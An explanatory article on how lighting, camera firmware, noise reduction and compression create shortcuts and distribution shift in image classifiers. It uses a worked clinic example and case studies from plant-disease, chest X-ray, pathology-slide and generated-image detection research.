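# Changed lighting, device software and noise reduction in training photographs: how capture conditions mislead image classifiers

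## How can the way a photograph was taken mislead a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes in an image and returns a category, such as ripe or unripe, healthy or diseased. Developers collect images whose categories they already know and label each one with the right answer. They then run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as often as possible, so they don't have to write out a rule for separating the categories. In medical work, the labels are usually positive for a person who has the condition and negative for a person who does not.

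A classifier with enough internal numbers can label its training images correctly by memorising them. Developers therefore hold some images back during training and test the classifier on those to predict how well it will perform on new images. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of held-out images that the classifier labels correctly. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) explain in *Model validation in machine learning* that the score on held-out images estimates future error only if those images reasonably represent the ones the classifier will be used on.

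That condition is hard to meet with photographs, because the subject is only part of what shapes them. The other factors, called capture conditions here, are the light, the device, its settings, its software version and the processing. If the capture conditions correlate with the labels, a classifier can score well by learning the conditions. If they change after training, even a classifier that learned the subject can fail, including on pictures that look unchanged to a person.

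### From the lamp to the file

Suppose a clinic photographs patches of skin with a single digital camera. The camera pipeline is the series of steps that turns the sensor readings into a stored image. A dedicated chip runs these steps in milliseconds. Firmware, the software inside the device, controls much of the process, and the maker can change it with an update. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical sequence.

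For each colour, the light that reaches the lens is the lamp's light multiplied by the fraction the skin reflects, so a warmer bulb sends relatively more red and less blue from the same skin. In a dim room, the camera lengthens the exposure, which risks blur from movement, or raises the gain (the ISO setting), the factor by which it multiplies the sensor's signal. A higher gain amplifies noise, the random variation in pixel values. Some of that noise is unavoidable because light arrives in discrete photons. Most phones have a fixed lens opening, so the firmware can adjust only exposure time and gain, which it balances automatically.

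The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells, typically one per pixel, each behind a red, green or blue filter. To clean up the readings, the chip subtracts the small positive value that a cell gives even in darkness, fills in defective cells' values from their neighbours, and brightens the edges of the frame, where less light falls. The edge correction varies slightly from picture to picture with the brightness, the gain and the estimated colour of the light, so a new lamp can affect the corners a little differently from the centre.

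Each cell measures one colour, but a finished pixel needs three. The chip estimates the missing two from nearby cells, a step called demosaicing, so two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary digital photograph are estimates. Most of the algorithms are proprietary, and many also clip highlights, sharpen and remove some noise. If an update swaps one algorithm for another, the differences should be concentrated around edges and fine texture such as hairs and pores, where the readings of neighbouring cells differ most. Lighting also affects the noise in the image. Demosaicing treats the three colour channels differently, and according to *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021), each channel then has its own relation between brightness and noise.

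White balance imitates the way people see a white shirt as white under both sunlight and a tungsten bulb. The camera estimates how strongly the light source registers in red, green and blue, then divides each channel by its estimate. Suppose a neutral grey card registers 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30 under the clinic's lamp. A correct estimate turns these into three equal values. If new firmware estimates the lamp's red at 0.55 instead of 0.60, every red value in the picture comes out about 9% higher, on both the card and the skin. A new lamp has a similar effect if the camera's estimate doesn't match it exactly. According to *DiColorimetry*, which describes a phone app for measuring colour in vegetable oils, automatic exposure and white balance may leave some variation even inside a light box with fixed geometry.

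Noise reduction replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. In one classic version, the bilateral filter, a neighbour's weight falls with its distance and with its difference in brightness:

weight = exp(−distance² / h_x²) × exp(−difference² / h_y²)

The constant h_x sets how far the filter averages, and h_y sets how readily it averages pixels of different brightness. If two adjacent pixels differ by 5 brightness levels, as they might in skin texture, the brightness factor is 0.37 when h_y is 5 and 0.78 when h_y is 10. A software update that changes this one constant can therefore double a neighbour's weight and flatten the texture. Many cameras also adjust these constants for gain and exposure, so skin can look smoother in a dimmer room without any update. Most phones also merge several frames into one picture. Averaging four frames of equal exposure halves the noise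 in a still scene, so new firmware that merges a different number of frames changes the grain of every later photograph.

The camera then adjusts colours and tones. A tone curve assigns an output brightness to each input brightness. The sensor may distinguish from 1,024 to 16,384 levels, but the stored image often has only 256 per channel, so some distinctions are lost, and the shape of the curve determines which survive. Some cameras use a separate curve for low light, so a change in lighting can change the curve, and a software update can replace it. Software alone can also change the colours. Delbracio and colleagues mention that makers may sell the same camera with different colour settings in different parts of the world, often slightly more vivid in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America.

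Demosaicing and noise reduction both blur the picture, and sharpening counteracts the blur. A common method subtracts a blurred copy from the image and adds a fraction κ of the difference back to the original. Where a pixel has brightness 120 and the blurred copy has 110, the result is 125 with κ at 0.5 and 130 with κ at 1. κ is a tuned setting that a software update can change. Sharpening amplifies any noise left over from a dim room just as it amplifies skin pores.

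Finally, the device resizes and compresses the picture, usually into the JPEG format, which saves space by storing fine detail coarsely. A noisy picture has more fine variation to lose than a clean one. Firmware can set the compression strength and output size. For instance, Canon's list of firmware updates for its EOS cameras includes new functions to crop and resize pictures during transfer and to convert files from HEIF, another image format, as well as a simpler way to set custom white balance. The list shows that updates can affect several stages of image processing, but not that they change how a photograph comes out under the same settings. The training program often resizes the picture again to the dimensions the classifier accepts.

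In the simulated pipeline of *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026), noise reduction and demosaicing produce most of the distortion, and JPEG compression adds artefacts even at the fairly high quality setting of 90. The order of the steps also varies. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) places noise reduction before white balance, but Delbracio and colleagues place it after the colour adjustments and add that some chips do it at both points. *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021) notes that, as a result, different cameras give the same scene different colours.

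Device makers design and tune these processing stages to make pictures "more palatable for human vision", in the words of *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017). A classifier receives pixel values, and a software update changes those values even when a viewer would welcome the change or never notice it. A capture trace is the pattern that a device or its processing leaves in the pixels. Deleting the date and camera model from the file's metadata does not remove it.

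### One thousand photographs

Suppose the clinic gathers 1,000 photographs, one per person, and the camera's maker updates its firmware partway through. Most of the people without the condition were photographed before the update, and most of those with it were photographed afterward.

| | After the update | Before the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Negative | 100 | 400 | 500 |
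| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

The update has divided the collection into two batches, which are groups of images that share their capture conditions. A batch effect is a difference between batches that comes from how the clinic collected the data, not from the people in the pictures. Here the batches have different mixes of positives and negatives, so a photograph's batch is a strong clue to its label. This is called confounding. Because batch and label go together, either could explain a classifier's success.

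Cramér's V measures how strongly two sets of categories go together, from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a comparison of statistics for tables like this one, gives the formula for two rows and two columns. With a and b for the two counts in the top row, and c and d for those in the bottom row:

V = |ad − bc| / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

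For the clinic, ad is 450 × 400 = 180,000 and bc is 50 × 100 = 5,000, so the numerator is 175,000. The four totals are 500, 500, 550 and 450, and the square root of their product is about 248,700, so V is about 0.70. If the 550 later photographs had contained 275 people of each kind, ad and bc would have been equal and V would have been 0.

Collections with more than two batches, such as five firmware versions, need the general form of V given in *An adaptive categorical effect size method based on intuitionistic meta fuzzy functions*. It is based on chi-squared, which measures how far the counts in a table depart from what independence would produce. The formula divides chi-squared by the number of photographs, then by one less than the number of rows or columns (whichever is smaller), and takes the square root. Dividing by the number of photographs matters because chi-squared grows with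 the size of the collection even when the strength of the association stays the same. V describes only the data, so a value of 0.70 means that a shortcut is available, not that the classifier used it.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces such cues to two origins. Some exist in the world, such as the water that tends to appear behind water birds. Others arise from how people gathered the sample, as the clinic's firmware cue did, since firmware does not cause skin disease. Ordinary training does not rule out this cue, because it uses only images and labels, with no statement of what makes a patch of skin positive. The survey also recommends reserving the word "confounder" for a common cause of two things, though much of the machine learning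 literature uses it for any shortcut. The clinic's recruitment schedule is a confounder in the strict sense, because it determined both who came when and which firmware was running that day.

A classifier could reach 85% accuracy using the shortcut alone, without any information about anyone's skin. A rule that labels every photograph from after the update positive and every earlier one negative would get 450 positives and 400 negatives right, or 850 out of 1,000.

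Testing on held-out images does not expose the rule. If the clinic sets aside 200 photographs at random, they will include, on average, 90 positives and 20 negatives from after the update, and 10 positives and 80 negatives from before it. The rule gets 170 of the 200 right, which is 85% again. Fresh random splits would give much the same figure each time, which might look reassuring. Baygin and colleagues warn against that inference because repetition reduces the scatter around an estimate but cannot fix a split that measures the wrong thing.

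Many classifiers produce a score rather than a yes or no, and their developers choose a threshold above which a case counts as positive. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a common performance measure that needs no threshold. It is the chance that the classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, and 1.0 means it separates them perfectly (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*).

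The batch rule scores a photograph 1 if it was taken after the update and 0 if it was taken before. Its AUROC is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, with each tie counted as half. Of the 250,000 pairs, the positive scores higher in 450 × 400 = 180,000, and the scores tie in 65,000. The AUROC is therefore 212,500 / 250,000 = 0.85. This matches the rule's accuracy only because the collection has as many positives as negatives.

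When the clinic starts using the classifier, the camera still has its new firmware, so every new photograph matches the later batch and the rule labels everyone positive. It correctly identifies everyone who has the condition but gives a false positive to everyone who doesn't. Accuracy drops to the proportion of people who have the condition, which is 50% if they resemble the original collection and 1% in a screening programme where one person in a hundred has it. The AUROC drops to 0.5 because all the scores are tied. *%diag_test*, a description of software for evaluating diagnostic tests, notes that this value fits both a test that guesses and one that gives everyone the same answer.

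A real classifier would seldom rely only on traces of how a photograph was taken. It might combine them with real signs of disease, score perhaps 92% on the held-out photographs, and lose only part of that performance in use. Researchers could not tell from the test score how much of it came from the signs of disease.

### When the conditions change after training

The clinic could still have had problems even if it had avoided confounding. Suppose it collects all 1,000 photographs before the update. They form a single batch, so the firmware cannot help to predict the label and the classifier has to use something else, such as the redness of the skin, which in this example is a genuine sign of the condition. A typical negative patch has a red value of 0.51, a typical positive one 0.60, and the threshold is 0.55. The classifier works on held-out photographs, and its test score is accurate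 for photographs from that camera in that state.

The update then raises every red value by 9%, as in the white-balance example. The typical negative patch moves from 0.51 to 0.556, just over the threshold, so many healthy people get a positive result. Such a difference between the training data and the data a model is later given is called distribution shift, and here it caused errors even though the model had not learned a shortcut.

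The AUROC would not reveal this failure, because it depends only on the order of the red values, and multiplying them all by the same number leaves that order unchanged. In a more extreme example from Van Calster and colleagues, dividing every estimated risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged but put people at very high risk below the threshold for treatment. In a screening programme, the damage would appear first in the screening recall rate, the share of screened people called back for further tests. (In machine learning, "recall" instead means the share of actual positive cases that a classifier finds.) Other updates would harm the ranking itself. If the classifier relied on fine skin texture and stronger noise reduction smoothed it away, sick and healthy skin would become harder to tell apart at any threshold.

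Not every shift does this much damage. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested encoders, which are trained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Each test image was classified by its closest matches among the training images. Accuracy usually fell only slightly when all the training images had been processed differently from the test image. Tying the processing to the labels had a much larger effect for some encoders and some kinds of processing. These were mostly small changes to general-purpose photographs, so the result is weak evidence about a major firmware revision on a medical camera, but it suggests that confounding can do more harm than a shift even when the processing differences are the same.

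The two faults also leave different evidence in the data. A classifier trained on confounded data fails on a kind of photograph it was trained on, since 550 of its 1,000 images came from the updated camera. Its collection also includes 150 photographs that the batch rule gets wrong, the 50 early positives and the 100 late negatives. The clinic that collected everything before the update has no such photographs, and no way of dividing its 1,000 images for testing could reveal the effect of the new firmware.

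## Has a classifier really learned the capture conditions instead of the subject?

### The tank detector

The most cited example is a story in which the US Army wanted a neural network (a classifier built from many simple adjustable units) to find tanks hidden among trees. Researchers trained one on photographs of woods with and without tanks, and it also labelled the held-out photographs correctly. On a fresh set of pictures, it did no better than guessing. Someone then noticed that the tank photographs had all been taken in different weather from the photographs of empty woods, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

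Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of this story, which disagree on almost every detail. In the earliest, from 1992, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus put the tanks in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 version reverses the weather and specifies 200 photographs, half of them held back. In Blay Whitby's 2012 version, the photographer took the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch, and the network learned the angle of the shadows. One person remembers hearing the story in 1984 about pigeons. In a version told in 2011 by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, the difference came from film processing instead of lighting. Someone had developed the two rolls differently, so one set of pictures came out a little darker, and the network was measuring the total light.

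Nobody has found an original report of the tank story. Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* (2015) points out that the Dreyfus article called the story a legend, while Hubert Dreyfus's book, published the same year as the article, repeated it almost word for word without that warning. Branwen traces the story to two events of the 1960s. In the first, Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall built an early network that recognised tanks in aerial photographs, and published on it in 1964. It worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Related work by the same group used a preprocessing step that removes absolute brightness, so their network may not have been able to learn the weather. The second event was a talk on tank detection that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in a 2013 email, about half a century later. He said he had suggested there that the network had only learned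 to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

Fredkin did not say that anyone confirmed this. Branwen suggests that listeners repeated the remark until people described the possible flaw as a real one, and that later tellers invented the failed test to complete the story. This is a good guess, but no record shows that Fredkin was listening to Kanal and Randall. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, nevertheless lists the tank detector as incident 29, with Branwen's page among its reports.

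Branwen concludes that the danger is real but that the tank story exaggerates it. Developers now commonly standardise the brightness of training images and randomly vary their colour, cropping and compression, which makes crude cues such as overall brightness less useful. They usually start from a network already trained on a million or more varied photographs, so it is already strongly biased towards edges and shapes. A saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence the output, should reveal when a network's output does not depend on the tank. Branwen also cites a 2011 experiment by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, in which a car classifier's score fell from 57% to 36% when they tested it on another collection of photographs. The drop was large, but the classifier had clearly learned something about cars. Branwen argues that if the problem were serious and common, people would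 have many real examples and would not need a fictional one.

Branwen lists some real examples. The closest to the legend comes from the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whose project photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol. Student workers photographed the specimens one box at a time, with the boxes sorted by class, and different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map showed that it was relying on the bubbles.

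Four larger cases test Branwen's view better. They mostly support the claim that such classifiers keep part of their skill, and researchers found the faults in public datasets rather than after users were harmed. But they give much less support to the idea that ordinary training practice prevents the problem.

### Leaf photographs

PlantVillage is a public collection of 54,305 photographs of single leaves in 38 classes, such as tomato with late blight or healthy apple. Its makers picked the leaves, laid them on a grey or black background and photographed them outdoors with one digital camera, on sunny or cloudy days. Many published classifiers score above 98% on it.

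In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) reduced each photograph to eight pixels, one at each corner and one at the middle of each side, where there is normally only background. Noyan trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on four fifths of these images. It classified 49.0% of the remaining fifth correctly.

Noyan compares the 49% accuracy with 2.6% for random guessing among 38 classes. That baseline is too low, because the classes differ greatly in size and a program can do better by favouring the big ones. One class, tomato yellow leaf curl virus, has 3,209 images even in a smaller version of the collection, and that is already about 6% of the full collection's 54,305. But always naming one class can't explain the result, since a class would need some 26,600 images for that to score 49%, and none comes near that size. Even so, "nineteen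 times better than chance" would overstate the result. As a control, Noyan took the same eight pixels from a collection of handwritten digits on uniform backgrounds. The forest scored 11.7% there, against 10% for guessing.

The device cannot be the explanation, since all the pictures came from one camera. That leaves the light, the background and the photographer's habits, and Noyan's test does not separate their effects. A person can see whether a background is grey or black, or whether the day was bright, but would have to sort thousands of photographs by class and compare them to notice that these conditions vary with the disease.

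In 2016, Mohanty and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their photographs and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. This might suggest that their network had relied on the leaves, but Noyan objects that the same light falls on the leaf as on the background. To show this, Noyan trained random forests on a single number, the blurriness of the image. They scored 11.7% on whole photographs, 10.8% on backgrounds alone and 10.0% on leaves alone, so removing the background hardly weakened this cue. The uneven class sizes matter more here than for the 49% score, because 10% is much closer to what a program could get by favouring large classes.

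An experiment with eight pixels shows that a shortcut was available, but it is weaker evidence about whether the published networks used it. The accuracy of Mohanty's network did fall from 99% to 31% on photographs from other online sources. But those photographs differed from the training photographs in many ways, so the distribution shift could have caused much of the drop even if the network used no shortcut.

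*Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei, 2026) tests what a trained network relies on. The study used 20,638 PlantVillage images in 15 classes, and the training included leaves on black and on random backgrounds to discourage the network from relying on the background. The final network scored 98.97% on the original test images, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone. Always naming the largest class would score about 15.5%, so the backgrounds helped only a little, and some leaf outlines were still visible in the background-only images. This is good evidence that the network no longer needs the background, but weaker evidence that it has learned to recognise disease, because the leaf-only images still contain the lighting from the day they were taken.

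Adding photographs can also worsen a dataset's capture bias. Noyan describes a later extension of PlantVillage to 58 classes, of which 28 were photographed only in the laboratory and 18 only in the field. A network could separate any of the 28 from any of the 18 by recognising the setting.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020 many teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Several had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a system to find out what it had learned.

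The first collection was assembled in the common way, with negatives from 112,120 radiographs taken at a single American hospital and positives from 408 radiographs that volunteers had gathered from scientific papers and websites. Source and label were perfectly correlated (Cramér's V = 1). In the second collection, both kinds of image came from the Valencia region of Spain, with 96,270 negatives from one hospital and 1,596 positives from several hospitals in the same system. The sources were more alike, but the negatives and positives still came from different periods, between which imaging methods may have changed.

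A network trained on the first collection did very well on its held-out images but lost half of its predictive performance on the second, Spanish collection. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the first collection gave a similar drop. The team then looked for explanations other than shortcuts. Simpler networks did no better. Counting Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not help either, which ruled out different definitions of "positive" as the cause.

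The direct evidence came from editing the images. Saliency maps had highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these letters between a positive and a negative radiograph. The swap multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative radiograph by about a million, and only 4 of 1,000 random swaps of equally large patches had a greater effect. It cut the odds for the positive radiograph by a factor of about 280, more than any of the 1,000 random swaps. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

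Anyone could have seen these cues. A radiologist would ignore a letter in the corner, but the network was not trained to. The letters, arrows and posture come from how staff made and annotated the image rather than from the camera, and only the brightness of the borders might come from image processing. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found subtler cues. It tested whether networks that each respond to one image property could tell positives from negatives. The networks for sharpness and contrast could do so in COVIDx, a widely used public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled.

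This case counts against Branwen's hope that pretraining protects a network, because DeGrave and colleagues started with a network pretrained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. It also limits what a test at another hospital can prove. Patient position differed between positives and negatives in both collections, so some of the performance that remained at the other hospital may also have come from a shortcut. Correcting the problem afterwards would have been hard. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school, that the usual techniques fail when source and outcome are perfectly correlated.

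Saliency maps did expose the fault, as Branwen expected, and there is no evidence that the fault hurt patients. ITN Online, a medical imaging news site, reported that several hospitals had installed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but that nobody could say whether they used it for care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, since doctors usually relied on laboratory tests.

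### Hospital signatures in tumour slides

To examine a tumour, a laboratory cuts a thin slice, stains it with purple-blue and pink dyes, and scans it under a microscope. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) holds more than 20,000 such scans from many hospitals, and researchers have trained networks on them to predict mutations and survival, among other things. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) asked how much of the networks' success came from recognising which hospital a scan came from.

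Researchers first trained networks to identify the hospital that had supplied a slide, using slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. The average AUROC for each cancer ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. A network given only clinical facts such as age, ancestry and tumour stage averaged 0.623, which suggests that biological differences between the hospitals' patients don't fully explain the higher scores.

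To compare the two explanations directly, the team marked 23 of 69 slides from a single hospital as targets. They varied how many targets had a biologically distinct form of breast cancer and how many had an artificially changed stain. When every target had the changed stain, the network identified them perfectly, and the biological difference no longer mattered much.

Howard and colleagues then measured the effect on medical predictions. They compared ordinary testing, in which slides from one hospital can appear in both the training and test sets, with a test that kept all of each hospital's slides in one set or the other. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict in the ordinary test, 51 became harder to predict and 20 were no longer detectable. Across all 58 features examined, AUROC fell by a modest 0.069 on average, but the losses were very uneven. Tumour grade and other features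 that pathologists can see under the microscope mostly remained predictable. The AUROC for predicting a patient's ancestry from breast cancer slides fell from 0.798 to 0.507, almost exactly chance. Some of the mutations that the networks could no longer detect were rare, and Howard and colleagues acknowledge that luck could explain part of those losses.

The ancestry result shows how the shortcut can harm particular people. The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the set where most of the breast cancer patients were of African ancestry. Networks trained on Chicago slides were more likely to label Chicago's European patients as African. This comparison covered only 20 patients, three of them European, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of its size.

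The stain was probably the largest cause. When the researchers arranged slides by how the hospital-naming network had represented them, the slides ran from mostly purple-blue to mostly pink. A pathologist could see that difference, but probably couldn't name the hospital from it. Converting the slides to grey or matching their colours weakened the hospital prediction, but the average AUROC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer, and differences in fine texture, which are harder to see, remained. Scanners, tissue preparation and JPEG compression may all contribute, but the study did not separate their effects. Colour matching and random colour changes, which are among the precautions Branwen lists, reduced the share of features that became undetectable from 36% to between 17% and 27%.

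Researchers then asked whether larger models would solve the problem, and the first follow-ups examined encoders. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) used 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. The output of an encoder trained on everyday objects could be used to identify a slide's institution with 70% accuracy. With an encoder of the same structure trained to classify cancers, accuracy rose to 86%, so the cancer training had made the institution easier to identify.

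Pathology foundation models are much larger encoders, which developers train on huge numbers of slide images and then reuse for many tasks. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 small image patches showing five types of cancer from five sources. For each patch they found the 50 patches that the encoder represented most similarly, and calculated:

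robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same hospital

Both counts cover all the patches. A value below 1 means that similarity depends more on the hospital than on the disease. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. The output of another model, Phikon-v2, identified the hospital with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

Information about the hospital does harm only if a classifier uses it, so de Jong and colleagues also examined the mistakes of a simple classifier that copies the labels of the most similar patches. If hospitals made no difference, about 20% of the patches that misled the classifier would have come from the same hospital as the patch it mislabelled. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the nearest misleading patches did.

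Later in 2025, *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues) introduced PathoROB, a larger public test. *Nature Communications* published the paper in June 2026. PathoROB covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind it, says the samples are balanced across centres, so the hospital gives no clue to the class. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), another pathology benchmark, the 20 models in the PathoROB study scored from 0.463 to 0.877 on a revised index where 1 is full robustness. Models with more training data tended to score higher. Performance still dropped between centres after stain matching and statistical correction of the encoders' output.

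Work from 2026 suggests that models are steadily becoming more robust, but the problem isn't solved. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve foundation models under eleven realistic disturbances. The models were more robust than older networks, but increasing their size beyond medium helped little. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models with a new measure and got similar rankings on different collections, so robustness appears to be a stable property of a model. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) retrained existing models to ignore stain and scanner. Their PathoROB scores all rose, by 0.048 to 0.366, to near 0.9, with only small changes in how well they separated the biological classes. Stain and scanner therefore probably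 account for much of the signature, since a model can lose a good deal of it without losing the biological information.

### Detectors of generated images

In the fourth case, the cue comes almost entirely from processing. Detectors of AI-generated images learn from real photographs and generated pictures. The photographs usually come from the web as JPEG files, while researchers often save the generated pictures as lossless PNG files, so the two classes have different compression histories before training starts.

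Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, studied this in GenImage, a large benchmark with pictures from eight generators. Most of its real photographs have a JPEG quality factor of 96 out of 100. The team trained standard detectors, then compressed the generated test pictures. Even at quality 95, the detectors began to label many of them as real.

This alone proves little, because compression might have erased the traces by which a detector recognises a generated picture. The decisive experiment therefore used real photographs that had never gone through JPEG, from a collection of faces called FFHQ. They contain no traces of a generator to erase. If the detector had learned only such traces, compressing these photographs should not have made them look more real to it. It did, as these figures for a detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney show:

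| Version of the real photographs | Share correctly labelled real |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed (PNG) | 80.45% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

A viewer would be unlikely to notice any difference between the first two versions, yet almost three quarters of the detector's errors disappeared.

Image size was a second cue. Each generator in GenImage produces pictures of one fixed size, while real photographs vary in size. The detectors resize every input to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves traces that depend on how much the image was resized. A typical photograph about 450 pixels wide shrinks more than a generated picture 256 pixels wide. The detectors made more mistakes on real photographs that were originally close in size to the generated training pictures. A person could read the original size from the file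 but would hardly recognise it in the resized image.

Grommelt and colleagues then retrained the detectors on pictures with matching compression and similar sizes. Average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another, even though the training set was three quarters smaller. The shortcuts had lowered some scores but inflated others. For example, a detector trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on those from Wukong, a generator with the same output size, once size no longer helped. The average gains can't be attributed to compression and size alone, because the team also changed the cropping, balanced the subject matter and compressed the PNG test files. Matching the compression alone improved accuracy across generators only slightly, though it made the detectors much less sensitive to compression.

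Other researchers accepted the criticism. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) examined the effect in several collections and found that some leading detectors behaved differently once both classes were uncompressed. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) built a corrected GenImage test set of 5,000 real and 5,000 generated pictures. By May 2026, *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) described compressing all of GenImage's generated pictures at quality 96 as established practice.

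The clearest demonstration of cause came the same month, when Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, trained one detector on compressed real photographs and uncompressed generated pictures, and another on the same pictures with the compression swapped. Each detector gives a score from 0 (real) to 1 (generated). Compressing test images lowered the first detector's scores by an average of 0.49 for real photographs and 0.57 for generated pictures, but raised the second detector's scores by 0.62 and 0.25. The detectors' training differed only in which class was compressed, so that difference must have caused the opposite shifts.

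Ricker and colleagues separate bias from a mere lack of robustness by comparing how a detector's scores for real and generated pictures shift when the pictures are altered. If compression only destroys evidence, the two sets of scores move towards the middle from opposite sides, whereas a biased detector's scores all move towards the same class. Each of the six published detectors they tested was biased under at least one of the changes they tried, which included resizing, rotation and conversion to grey. AIDE's scores shifted towards "real" under compression while its average accuracy rose, so a developer watching only the accuracy would have thought that compression helped.

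*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) studied detectors that do not learn from labelled examples and so cannot pick up a shortcut in the usual way. On the original GenImage files, heavy compression seemed to raise one detector's AUROC by 0.022. When the researchers equalised the files by re-encoding them all at quality 95, this apparent benefit halved but the ranking of the detectors stayed the same, so the uneven files had distorted the measurements without creating the differences between methods. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) gave real and generated pictures identical JPEG settings and found that detectors still relied on traces spread across the whole image, so compression is only one of the cues they can use.

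The original mistake still occurs. In one collection examined by *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), all the real images shared one table of JPEG settings and all the generated ones shared another, so a program could have told the classes apart from the file headers alone. The detectors in that study did badly on a second collection, made of screenshots, where uniform rescaling and recompression had removed the difference. Because the compression and the kind of picture changed together, the detectors may have failed because they lost the compression cue or because screenshots were unfamiliar.

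## How can a difference that nobody sees decide the answer?

A network can measure the same small property at every pixel and average the results. Over the whole image, this can let it detect with near certainty a difference too faint for a person comparing the photographs spot by spot to see.

### Averaging over thousands of pixels

Suppose the clinic's firmware update makes noise reduction slightly stronger. On an even patch of skin, fine grain scatters the pixel values around their average. The update reduces the standard deviation, the typical size of that scatter, from 4.0 to 3.9 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255. A single pixel gives almost no evidence of which firmware was running. For instance, a value 5 levels above the average is only about 1.5% more likely before the update than after.

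The closest measurement of what people can see comes from medical scans. In *Perceptual thresholds for differences in CT noise texture*, Oostveen, Boedeker and colleagues (2024) showed observers three squares of artificial grain and asked which of two matched the third. Observers answered correctly 80% of the time when the grain's strongest spatial frequency differed by roughly 10%. Radiologists did no better than students and trainees in imaging. The test varied the grain's coarseness, not its strength, so it is only an indirect guide to whether people can see a 2.5% change in strength. But the observers saw the squares side by side, with nothing else in them to distract from the grain.

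A convolutional network, a common kind of image classifier, computes the same weighted sum at every position in the picture. If the weights subtract the average of a pixel's neighbours from the pixel itself, the smooth skin tone mostly disappears and the grain remains. Positive and negative remainders would cancel in a plain average, but the network's standard operations can set the negative ones to zero first. A later layer then averages over the whole image, giving a number that rises with the strength of the grain. Training can produce this calculation without anyone programming it, if the number helps to predict the labels.

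For n independent pixels whose grain has standard deviation σ, the measured standard deviation typically misses the true one by about

standard error = σ / √(2n)

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so the standard error of the estimate is 4.0 / √(2 × 50,176), or about 0.013 grey levels. With a threshold at 3.95, midway between the values for the two firmware versions, an estimate must be off by 0.05, or about four standard errors, to land on the wrong side. That happens about 4 times in 100,000.

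This assumes that the grain in one pixel is independent of the grain in the next. That is nearly true on the sensor, but *Natural Steganography in JPEG Domain with a Linear Development Pipeline* (2020) explains that demosaicing averages neighbouring sensor readings, which makes nearby pixels vary together. The three colour channels also don't provide three times as much evidence as one, because their noise is correlated. *How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?* (2024) found correlations from about 0.4 to 0.89, depending on the demosaicing algorithm.

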